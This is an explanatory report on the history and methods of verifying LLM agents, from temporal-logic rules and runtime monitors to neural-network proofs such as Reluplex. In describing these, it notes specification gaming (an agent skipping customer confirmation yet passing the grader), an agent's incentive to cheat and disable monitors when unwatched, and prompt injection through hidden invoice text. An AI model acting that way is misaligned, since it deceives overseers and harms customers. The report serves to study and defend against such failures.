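# Academic research on verifying LLM agents since 2018: the early problems and the state of the field

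## What an LLM agent is and what verifying one means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again. The actions may be searches, database changes, payments or shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), so a bad choice can lose money or destroy data. Verifying an agent means gaining assurance that it meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. Seven problems recur in the research: specification, environment, scale, test coverage, oversight, multiple agents and untrusted text. "Agent verification" can also mean checking an agent's identity, such as whose agent it is, which is a separate matter.

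### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold, passes it information and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function. The two work in a loop, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) break into five steps in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The scaffold sends the model all the text gathered so far and gets an output back (infer). If the output contains a tool call, the scaffold extracts the function's name and arguments (invoke) and runs the function (execute), which is the only step that changes anything outside the program. The scaffold then adds the result to the text (feedback), and the loop starts again. If the output contains no tool call, it goes to the user as the answer and the run ends (terminate).

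A run in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, illustrates how an LLM agent works. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a second language model played the customer, Yusuf Rossi, who wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. Rossi declined to give an email address but offered a name and postcode. The agent called a look-up function with those details and got back a customer number. It fetched the order, then the list of keyboards in stock, and proposed a swap that included a refund of $3.17. Rossi agreed. The agent then called the exchange function, and the database marked the order "exchange requested".

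Then Rossi brought up the thermostat. The model described the swap, Rossi again agreed, and the model called the exchange function a second time. This time the function returned an error, because the order no longer had the status "delivered". The model passed the conversation to a human. The store's policy, which the model had from the start, allows one exchange call per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first.

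A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results. In Kamath and colleagues' version, each entry contains the tool, its arguments, the relevant stored data just before the call, and the output. Messages typed by a customer have no entry, so checking whether Rossi agreed would require the scaffold to log the "yes" as an event too, for instance through a button.

Two features of the loop matter throughout this report. First, a check can run between the model's request and the scaffold's execution of it. Second, the agent's next choice depends on information from outside. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated customer of a phone company 30 tools of its own, such as a switch for airplane mode, so the situation can change while the agent does nothing. Information from outside can also be hostile. Tool results join the same running text as the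 developer's instructions, so an attacker who can write a product review or an email that the agent will read can include a sentence phrased as an order, intending the agent to treat it as an instruction. Such planted text is called a prompt injection.

### Verification, validation and grading

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification meets people's needs. The difference has practical consequences, though workplaces often use the words interchangeably. In Rossi's case, the store's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode. Kamath and colleagues wrote a sample rule to formalise the policy, which requires a successful email look-up before the agent opens an order. An agent bound by that rule alone would pass verification and still turn Rossi away. Further proof wouldn't reveal the mistake,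 because the agent does exactly what the rule requires.

A specification can also be too loose. In *τ-bench*, the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an agent's work passes) is a program that compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's replies for required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could breach the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer first and still pass. Gaps like this allow specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal or test while defeating its purpose.

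*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a measure that is meant to close that gap. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking the specification on the way. Rossi's run does not count as a success because the agent followed the confirmation rule but did not exchange the thermostat. The unconfirmed return does not count either, because the agent broke that rule, even though the database ended up correct.

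### One rule, checked by hand

The retail and airline policies in *τ-bench* require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* keeps this requirement. We use a simpler version here, in which the agent must not make a payment until the customer confirms.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. Its commonest form, linear temporal logic, adds a handful of operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

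- **G** p: p holds at every step from here on.
- **F** p: p holds at some step, now or later.
- **X** p: p holds at the next step.
- p **U** q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

The payment rule can be written as (not pay) **W** confirm, where **W** is the "weak until". **W** is the usual alternative to **U** when q may never happen, because it also accepts a trace without q as long as p holds throughout. **U** would be too strict here because it requires the confirmation to come eventually. If a customer heard the price and left, the agent would break the rule even though no money had moved.

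Here are two traces with the same four events.

| Step | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent looks up the order | agent looks up the order |
| 2 | agent states the amount | agent states the amount |
| 3 | customer confirms | agent pays |
| 4 | agent pays | customer confirms |

In the good trace, steps 1 and 2 contain no payment, and step 3 contains the confirmation. The rule imposes no restrictions after that, so the payment at step 4 is allowed. In the bad trace, the payment comes at step 3, before any confirmation. This violates the rule, and the confirmation at step 4 doesn't undo the violation.

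Rules like these, which a trace breaks at an identifiable moment, are safety properties in the technical sense. By contrast, a checker can find a breach of "After every payment, send a receipt" only when the run tries to end, because until then the receipt may just not have gone out yet. The rule language of Kamath and colleagues has both kinds, called Before and After, and their system reports an error if the model tries to finish with an After rule unmet.

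The payment rule also permits payments the customer did not approve. If a customer confirms $40 and the agent pays $400, the formula is still satisfied. Rules in Kamath and colleagues' language can therefore compare arguments, which here would mean requiring an earlier confirmation *for the same amount*. Even then, a single confirmation would allow two identical payments, because the Before rule requires only at least one earlier event.

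### Ways of checking

There are several ways to check whether an agent follows a rule. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, which covers every case that a model of the system allows. ("Model" here means a simplified mathematical description, not a language model.) Its most automatic form is model checking. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) describes the task as establishing whether a model of the system satisfies a logical formula that encodes the specification. A program searches all the states the model can reach and either finds no violation or returns an example of one.

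Suppose a payment agent is described by only two facts, whether the customer has confirmed and whether the agent has paid. That gives four possible states, and the forbidden one is "paid, not confirmed". If the scaffold blocks the payment function until it has logged a confirmation, a search that lets the language model request anything at every step will never reach the forbidden state. The proof holds however the language model works, but only if the description is accurate. If the real system has a second function that also moves money, the proof does not cover it.

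Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts give 1,048,576 states. Kouvaros calls this growth, known as state-space explosion, the main drawback of model checking.

Theorem proving provides the same kind of certainty in a different way. A person or a program builds a chain of logical steps from definitions to a conclusion, and a proof checker confirms each step. Because the argument is general, it can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible amount and order number, which no search could list. Dantas and colleagues rate it the strongest form of assurance in their review but found it used only where an agent's plan or policy is program code.

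Testing runs the agent on chosen examples rather than every possible case and checks the outcomes. If 300 independent runs produce no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than about 1% of runs, but only in situations like those tested. A shop with a million conversations a year could still see thousands of violations, and an attacker will look for situations that nobody tested.

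A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action as the agent runs and may block it. It checks only the trace of the current run, so it does not have to predict what the agent might do.

Soundness and completeness describe how far any of these methods can be trusted. A method is sound if everything it declares safe satisfies the specification, and complete if it recognises everything that is safe. A monitor that blocks every payment is sound with respect to the payment rule, but it is useless because it also blocks legitimate payments. A monitor that allows every payment is complete but not sound. In work on neural networks, completeness has a slightly different meaning. Kouvaros calls a method complete if it can in principle always return a definite answer, and incomplete if it may be unable to decide. People use incomplete methods because they handle larger networks. Soundness is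 always relative to the specification, so a sound checker given the email-only rule would certify the agent that turned Rossi away.

### Before, during and after a run

Dantas and colleagues distinguish three points at which a check can happen. A check before the run can prevent any action, since none has been taken yet, but it needs the complete plan, which a customer-service agent rarely has. Rossi's agent could not choose a keyboard before it had seen the stock list and heard Rossi's second choice. The scaffold, with its list of tools and its permissions, does exist before the run, and checking it can establish that certain actions are impossible whatever the model requests.

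A check during the run happens after the model requests a call and before the call is executed. Kamath and colleagues add the proposed call to the trace and test whether the extended trace still satisfies the rules. If it does not, they have the model produce a different call. This kind of check would stop the payment at step 3 of the bad trace above.

A monitor cannot judge actions that the model has not yet proposed. With the rule "one exchange call per order", it would have allowed Rossi's agent to exchange the keyboard, since that first call broke no rule, and would have blocked the thermostat exchange. But the first call was the mistake, because after it no permitted sequence of exchange calls could finish the job. The store's own software likewise rejected the second call, and the customer still went without the thermostat.

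After the run, the whole trace is available and can be used to find any receipts that were never sent. A check at this point can't prevent errors in that run, but it can prompt a correction, provide evidence about what went wrong and lead to changes before the next run. How useful this is depends on the action, since staff can reverse a mistaken exchange request more easily than a payment to a thief.

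### What 2018 marks

Encyclopaedia accounts date the academic study of LLM-agent verification too early, to 2018, when there were hardly any such agents to study. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google published BERT that October. Both models processed text but came with no means of acting on anything.

LLM agents developed in stages. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued a command, such as a search, click or scroll, and received an updated summary of the page before issuing the next. It used these commands only to read. In April 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a system that connected a language model to a robot. Each of the robot's skills had a short description, such as "pick up the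 can", and a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed in the current situation. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a model alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations. A thought does not change the environment, but it stays in the running text and shapes the next action.

In June 2023 OpenAI built the pattern into its products as function calling. A developer describes some functions, the model returns a structured request to call one, and the developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back (Willison, 2023). Any programmer could then connect a model to a database or a payment service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

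Verification research in 2018 dealt with agents that did not use language models. Kouvaros surveys a decade of results from Imperial College London on two such kinds, programmed agents and neural agents. Programmed agents, such as the robots in a swarm, follow explicit rules. One result from 2018 is a way to compute the largest proportion of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate. Neural agents, which researchers began to verify at about that time, compute their actions with a small neural network.

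Dantas and colleagues start their review in 2022 and call the years before it the "pre-LLM-agent era". The methods described above appear later still in their review. All 15 of the studies that they class under model checking, theorem proving, runtime monitoring or static analysis (the inspection of code or workflows without running them) date from 2025 or 2026. Their search was not exhaustive, and a repeat of it found some studies that they had missed, including one on a system called GuardAgent from June 2024. Even counting those, the first of these systems came about six years after the date in the encyclopaedias.

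## How the verification problems were first stated, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers published a series of agenda papers on the obstacles to verifying AI systems. An agenda paper lists open problems and suggests ways to work on them, usually with few or no experiments. These papers are good evidence of which problems researchers considered hard, but hardly anyone had tried the proposed solutions yet, so they are weak evidence of which problems actually were. Most of the seven problems appear in papers that predate LLM agents and were written with self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs in mind.

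### Programmed agents

By 2016 agent verification was an established field, but the agents were ordinary programs. A systematic review from 2018 covers 231 studies published between 1995 and January 2017. Of the studies sorted by technique, the largest group, 96 studies or about 44%, used model checking or a related formal method. Testing and debugging during development came next with 36 studies, and 20 used runtime verification. Researchers most often checked temporal rules like the payment rule, in 47 studies. Another 23 studies checked what agents know, for instance whether a buying agent can ever pay without knowing that the seller has accepted.

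Model checking suited these agents because people had written them line by line. Many followed the belief-desire-intention design, in which the program keeps explicit records of the agent's beliefs, its goals and the actions it has chosen. A model checker can treat each combination of these records as a state and search every state, but a large language model keeps no such records.

The counts measure only how popular each technique was, because the reviewers selected papers for proposing a technique, whatever its results. They also noticed some gaps. About half of the work (49%) applied to designs, before any agent ran, and only a quarter to running agents. None of the studies detected breaches of what the reviewers called quality properties, which include safety, reliability and trust. Agents that had passed verification could still behave unpredictably once they began to interact. This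 is the problem of many agents, the oldest of the seven. Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge published a paper on the formal verification of multi-agent systems in 1997.

### Five challenges for systems that learn

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) examined what happens to formal verification when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data. They had written a first version in July 2016, after a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. A formal verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. It answers yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which shows how the property can be violated. Engineers know how to supply all three inputs for a circuit or a device driver, but Seshia and colleagues saw problems with each of them for a system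 that learns. They took most of their examples from driving.

The first problem was how to model the environment. A device driver communicates with the rest of the computer through a fixed interface, so an engineer can prove it correct for any behavior the interface permits. This doesn't work for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. If the model lets other drivers do anything at all, the verifier reports so many collisions that would never happen that its output is useless. The alternative is to learn a narrower model of human drivers from data, but then the proof depends on the quality of the data.

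The difficulty is greatest where safety depends on other people behaving reasonably. A car has this problem because it cannot block another car, whereas the scaffold in the previous section blocks an unconfirmed payment whatever the customer or the language model does.

The next problem was specification. Part of a self-driving car's software has to distinguish people from other objects. A mathematical specification of that part would have to define what a person looks like to a camera, and nobody knows how to write such a definition. Seshia and colleagues suggested that engineers instead specify what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, and leave the learned component without an exact specification of its own. The payment rule follows the same approach, since it refers to payments and confirmations and not to the language model. But the approach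 only helps if the terms in the rule are easy to recognise. The scaffold can detect a payment because it is a tool call. Whether a customer has agreed may depend on what a sentence means, in which case the rule still contains a concept that nobody knows how to define.

The third and fourth challenges concerned learned components and the software tools for analysing them. In 2017 a neural network with "thousands of parameters" (the numbers that training adjusts) already counted as hard to model, even without further training. A 2022 revision of the agenda mentions networks with up to 60 million parameters. Cars are also hard to analyse because they combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a change of gear. Even for a simple class of such systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable. Seshia and colleagues concluded that researchers must either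 find narrower but still realistic classes of problem or accept methods that sometimes give no answer or miss a violation.

Seshia and colleagues' fallback was testing, but useful tests were also difficult to generate. Other researchers had shown that a neural network could misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice, so a useful test generator had to do more than produce strange inputs. Seshia and colleagues wanted the inputs to be legal, resemble real examples and follow a controlled random distribution, so that a tester could draw conclusions about cases outside the test set.

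Their last challenge was to design systems that are correct by construction, developing the proof along with the system. They doubted this was possible for tasks like driving, and recommended combining proofs at design time with checks at run time. In one arrangement, a simple controller that has been proven safe takes over when a more complicated one goes wrong. In another, engineers work out which assumptions about the environment a proof depends on, and the system monitors whether they still hold. The researchers had managed to extract such assumptions only in simple cases.

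This agenda therefore already contains four of the seven problems: specification, environment, scale and test coverage. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) stated the test coverage problem more precisely. In the usual notation, M ⊨ P means the system M satisfies the property P, and E, M ⊨ P means it does so in the environment E. For a learned model, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for data, including the data used to train and test the model and the data it will receive later.

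The new letter changes what a proof must cover. A traditional proof covers all inputs or all runs. A model trained on photographs of roads is not supposed to work on every possible image, so a proof should cover only some range of data distributions (descriptions of how likely each input is), and someone has to specify that range. Wing noticed that specifying it could become circular. Describing unseen data requires assumptions, and these may be the same ones used to build the model. If they are wrong, the model and the proof share the mistake. She suggested checking the description of the data with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

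The number of tests therefore matters less than the population they represent. Ten thousand test conversations with polite customers reveal little about how an agent will handle fraudsters. Wing also acknowledged that some properties people want, such as transparency and ethical use, may never have a formal definition, and verification can cover only properties that someone has formalised.

### Wrong goals and work that people cannot judge

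Machine-learning researchers used "specification" differently, to mean the reward function, a formula that scores an agent's behaviour. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presented a set of small artificial worlds, each with a reward function the agent could see and a hidden performance function that measured what the designers really wanted. A task posed a specification problem if the two functions differed, and a robustness problem if they matched but the agent could still go wrong, for instance because conditions had changed or an adversary had interfered. Neither of the two learning agents tested solved the tasks satisfactorily.

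The hidden function makes it possible to check separately whether the agent did what it was told and whether it was told the right thing, which a single score combines. This works only because the designers wrote down what they wanted, which is the difficult part outside a toy world. In 2018 DeepMind researchers added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness. Assurance means monitoring and controlling a system in operation. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories.

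Formal methods researchers worried that they could not write a specification, while machine-learning researchers worried that they had written a bad one and that a capable agent would exploit it. The danger is greater in machine learning, because a proof against a faulty formula only fails to rule out some bad behaviour, whereas training on a faulty reward pushes the agent to find the fault.

Another problem was that people cannot judge a system's performance on every task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguished tasks by how well a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system can learn by imitation. A person cannot perform a robot's backflip but can tell a good one from a bad one. On other tasks, a person cannot even judge the result, because the behaviour is too complicated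 to follow or an answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

The paper compared these levels to classes of problem in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that ranks problems by how much work they take. Finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can take enormous effort, but checking a proposed trip is easy. The question of whether such a trip exists is written ∃x. H(x), or "there is an x that passes the check H". If a user wants an agent to write a program that withstands every attack, the question becomes ∃x ∀y. H(x, y), or "there is a program x that passes the check H for every attack y". Even with the program in hand, the user still has to consider every attack, which takes a proof because testing tries only some of them.

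Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a model to stand in for the user's judgement, and using earlier agents to help people judge later ones. They explained that people might need this help because work can be too technical (machine code), too complex (a company's computer network) or too slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem).

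Leike and colleagues' plan assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted exceptions. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question reveals so little that checking it may take as much work as finding it, though asking for an explanation as well can restore the advantage. The analogy with complexity theory makes the assumption plausible but does not show that it holds for tired or hurried people. Their list of dangers also includes the "absent supervisor", a problem more of attention than of ability, in which an agent has an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching and to disable whatever monitors it.

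Leike and colleagues listed formal proof among the ways to establish trust, along with testing, better design, theoretical guarantees and interpretability (making a network's inner workings understandable to people). They also imagined safety certificates that a developer could show to a third party, either a machine-checkable proof or a score on a secret test. But they expected that some human intentions could not be stated precisely in formal terms, so a system would have to learn the specification from people. A proof that the system meets a learned specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate. Training a network to be easier to verify could make things worse, because the network might learn to exploit loopholes in that specification.

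Leike and colleagues were more hopeful about scale. They thought that verifying agents of a practical size "might soon be within reach", as researchers had just verified properties of networks with over a million parameters. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the networks that people wanted to use had grown far beyond the ones in the forecast.

### What changed when agents began to use language models

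In 2021 Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind moved the discussion to language in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They considered agents that could only produce text and had no tools, so the harms they discussed came mostly from what a system might say, such as deceptive or manipulative statements. They traced these to misspecification, the same mismatch between stated and intended goals that earlier researchers had studied in game-playing agents. The paper came out nine months before WebGPT, and harms from actions such as making payments or deleting files were not yet the concern.

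Once the text could trigger actions, the systems differed in several ways from those the earlier agendas had described, starting with rules written in ordinary language. A developer gives an LLM agent its policy as a document in English. Much of the attraction is that nobody needs to know logic to write such a policy, but a model checker cannot use it until somebody translates it into a formal language. In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues published a position paper with a roadmap for combining language models with formal methods. In the roadmap, formal tools check what the models produce, and the models make formal tools easier to use, for example by translating requirements into logic. A language model's translation would itself need to be checked.

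LLM agents also often form their plans during the run, which leaves no complete plan to verify beforehand. A programmed agent usually picks from plans that its developer wrote in advance. Leike and colleagues had suggested splitting an agent in two, with one part writing a plan that people can read and the other carrying it out once the user has approved it. This works for a recipe but is less useful for a conversation like Rossi's.

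OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, from December 2023, relies more on controlling the agent while it runs. It recommends that developers and users test whether an agent suits its task, limit what it can do, ask for human approval before important actions, make its activity readable, monitor it automatically and keep the ability to shut it down. The paper does not offer a way to prove that an agent will behave as intended, and it treats several of these practices as open research questions.

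Outputs became random as well. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random using those probabilities. An agent can therefore grant a refund one day and refuse the same request the next. Wing had already said that learned models would require reasoning about probabilities. Model checkers for probabilistic systems had existed long before, but they need the probabilities as input, and nobody can list them for every conversation an agent might have.

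In 2023, Huang and colleagues surveyed the verification and validation of language models, citing more than 370 references. They grouped the available methods into falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. They focused more on the model than on the agent around it. The survey shows which methods researchers hoped to carry over from smaller neural networks, but contains much less about whether a chain of tool calls would satisfy a rule.

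The last difference was that an LLM agent receives its instructions and its observations in the same stream of text. In a 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues had expected the opposite. They listed security as one benefit of giving agents instructions in natural language. The instructions would reach the agent by a route of their own, and the researchers expected attackers to have more trouble faking them than faking what the agent observed in the world. This was reasonable for an agent that saw images and received its instructions as text.

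Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In February 2023 the security researchers Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text for the system to find without ever talking to it, and demonstrated it against real applications. Their paper is better evidence than the agendas in one respect, because a working attack proves that the weakness exists, but it does not show how often attackers will succeed against a given defence.

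### The seven problems

The table gives each problem a definition, its first clear statement with the community that made it, and an example involving an LLM agent.

| Problem | Definition | First clear statement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stating the required behaviour precisely enough to check, without losing what people meant | Formal methods: Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | A policy allows refunds for "damaged" goods, and nobody has defined damage |
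| Environment | Describing everything outside the agent that can affect whether an action is acceptable | Formal methods: Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | A colleague edits a file after the agent has read it and before the agent overwrites it |
| Scale | Analysing a system whose parts, states or inputs are too numerous for a proof or search to finish | Formal methods, for learned systems: Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | The agent's next action depends on billions of parameters and a long conversation |
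| Test coverage | Knowing how far results on tested cases apply to untested ones | Formal methods: Seshia and colleagues, 2016, and Wing, 2020 | An agent tested on single orders meets a customer who wants to merge three |
| Oversight | Judging an agent's work when people cannot check it unaided or watch all of it | Alignment: Irving and colleagues and Leike and colleagues, 2018 | An agent delivers 5,000 lines of working code, one of which leaks passwords |
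| Many agents | Predicting what agents will do together when each has passed its checks alone | Multi-agent systems: Fisher and Wooldridge, 1997 | A buying agent and a selling agent each wait for the other to confirm |
| Untrusted text | Preventing text that an agent reads as information from acting as an instruction | Computer security: Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | An invoice contains hidden words telling the agent to change the bank details |

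The dates mark when each problem was clearly stated in research on agents and learned systems, but some of the ideas are older. Programmers knew long before this research that tests cannot cover everything. A milder version of the oversight problem also appeared in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues asked in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* how to supervise an agent whose results take too many resources to check often. The papers from 2018 added the case in which a person could not check the result without help, however much time or money they had.

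The problems overlap, and a solution to one can depend on another. Suppose an agent reads hidden words in an invoice and then pays it. The attack exploits untrusted text. If the payment rule doesn't restrict who receives the money, the attack can succeed without breaking the rule, which is a fault of specification. If the developers tested only on invoices without hidden words, test coverage was also poor. Separating the problems is useful because they have different remedies. Developers can rewrite the rule without changing the tests, and testing on more invoices without hidden words would not have revealed the attack.

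The agendas cover the problems unevenly. Seshia and colleagues devoted a section to the environment and mentioned other agents mainly as cars and drivers within it. Leike and colleagues considered only a single agent with a single user, setting aside conflicts between users. Wing asked which properties of a whole system follow from properties of its parts. That question applies to groups of agents, though her examples were components of one system. For several years, then, experts on interacting agents and experts on learned behaviour largely wrote separate literatures.

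### What each community would accept as an answer

Suppose a payment agent pays without confirmation once in every 10,000 conversations. A formal methods researcher would say the agent violates its specification, since a single counterexample is enough to show that. A machine-learning researcher would see a failure rate of 0.01%, which may be far better than that of last year's agent or a human clerk. An alignment researcher would ask how the failures were detected, because the figure may be worthless if the same agent also writes the log that people use to count its mistakes.

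Seshia and colleagues described part of this mismatch. Specifications in formal methods are usually either true or false of a run, while machine learning uses rewards and losses, which come in degrees. They proposed specifications that return a number. If a car must stay two metres from any object, a run in which it comes no closer than 2.5 metres satisfies the rule with half a metre to spare. Engineers can then look for runs with a shrinking margin before the rule is broken. Rules for LLM agents often lack such a natural margin, as with a rule that payment must come after confirmation, which a run either satisfies or violates.

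In the machine-learning approach, a failure rate describes a particular distribution of conversations, and an attacker does not draw from that distribution. If one invoice in a million causes a wrong payment and the attacker knows how to write it, every invoice from the attacker will cause one. It is then unclear what Wing's D should be, because the data now depend on the agent's weaknesses. An average score can still help a shop choose between two agents for ordinary customers.

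Alignment researchers set a relative standard. Leike and colleagues considered complete trust both impossible and unnecessary, and aimed for enough confidence to say that a new system is more aligned than the current ones. This goal is more modest than a proof, but it requires a trustworthy judge of what people wanted, which a proof doesn't supply. Formal methods researchers assume such a judge when they take the specification as given.

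Researchers continued to seek proof as language models spread. A 2024 proposal would require a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. These closely resemble the inputs that Seshia and colleagues listed in 2016, and they are still hard to supply. The newer proposal is more ambitious because its world model has to cover whatever the system might affect, while the older examples needed to model only the road around a car.

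*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the standards of engineers who certify aircraft and other dangerous machinery, and argues that testing alone cannot give assurance where people need very high confidence. By the arithmetic of the previous section, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, all representative of real use, and any change to the model means starting the count again. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. Engineers can meet that requirement for the scaffold, which is ordinary code, but nobody can yet meet it for a language model with billions of parameters.

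## Proofs about the neural network itself

In 2018, researchers could prove how an agent would behave if the neural network controlling it was small enough. They asked which states the agent could reach from a given set of starting states, and the agent was safe if none of the reachable states was forbidden. A program treated the network as a long list of equations and searched for a solution that violated the specification, so nobody had to understand why the network worked.

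### Which states can the agent reach?

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) described an agent and its environment as a closed loop. The environment's state is a list of numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. The network takes the state s as input and outputs an action, and the two together determine the next state, s′ = t(s, f(s)), where f is the network and t is the environment. Other tools of the time checked only what a network could output, not how that output affected the environment.

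The networks consisted of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at a corner, which makes exact proofs possible.

Suppose a cart's position x can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The controller is a single ReLU that outputs u = max(0, 0.5 − x), and the next position is x + u. The specification says that the position must never exceed 1. The quickest check tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

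- 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- u lies between 0 and 0.5.
- x + u lies between 0 and 1.5.

The check fails because 1.5 is over the limit, even though the controller is safe. The 1.5 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x is 0. Interval bounds ignore how u depends on x. They are sound, because the true value always lies inside the interval, but they are incomplete and often fail to approve a safe controller.

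Splitting the problem at the corner of the ReLU gives an exact answer:

- If x is at most 0.5, then u = 0.5 − x and the next position is exactly 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, then u = 0 and the next position is x, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every starting position, so the cart cannot pass 1 on the first step. The next position is again between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies to every later step. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can never leave. Finding one extends a proof about a single step to all steps.

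### Why the number of cases explodes

Akintunde and colleagues left the splitting to a standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These are lists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their encoding of the cart's controller needs one extra variable, d, which records whether the unit is on (1) or off (0):

- u ≥ 0
- u ≥ 0.5 − x
- u ≤ 0.5d
- u ≤ 0.5 − x + 0.5(1 − d)
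- d is 0 or 1

If d is 1, the second and fourth lines force u to equal 0.5 − x, and the first line then requires x to be at most 0.5. If d is 0, the first and third lines force u to be 0, and the second requires x to be at least 0.5. The two values of d therefore reproduce the two cases above. A solver maximizing x + u finds a maximum of 1.

For a whole network, the program writes these lines for every unit, adds the environment's rules and a description of the forbidden states, and checks whether any solution exists. A solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the agent cannot reach a forbidden state. To check several steps, the program repeats the list once per step and uses each copy's result as input to the next.

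Each unit can be on or off, so n units give 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Only units that could be in either state add to this count. If the cart always started between 0.6 and 1, for example, 0.5 − x would always be negative and the unit would always be off. Practical tools therefore compute interval bounds first, to settle as many units as possible before splitting the rest into cases.

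Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the round-trip puzzle in the previous section. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because it only requires running the network. But no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases, and such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. This explains part of the difficulty with scale, which Seshia and colleagues had listed among their challenges. The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify.

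### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. Its advice originally came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers (the layers between input and output). It took five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scored five options, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that left infinitely many situations untested.

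The method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily hold values that no ReLU could produce, instead of choosing on or off for every unit at the start. It repairs these values one by one, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

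Most of the properties held. For example, Reluplex proved that 42 networks would never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft was directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, a fault that engineers planned to fix by retraining the network.

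One result shows how verification depends on validation. The specification said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The specification was wrong because it did not account for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

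Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The proofs also covered only individual pieces of advice, and whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision depends on how it and the other aircraft move afterwards.

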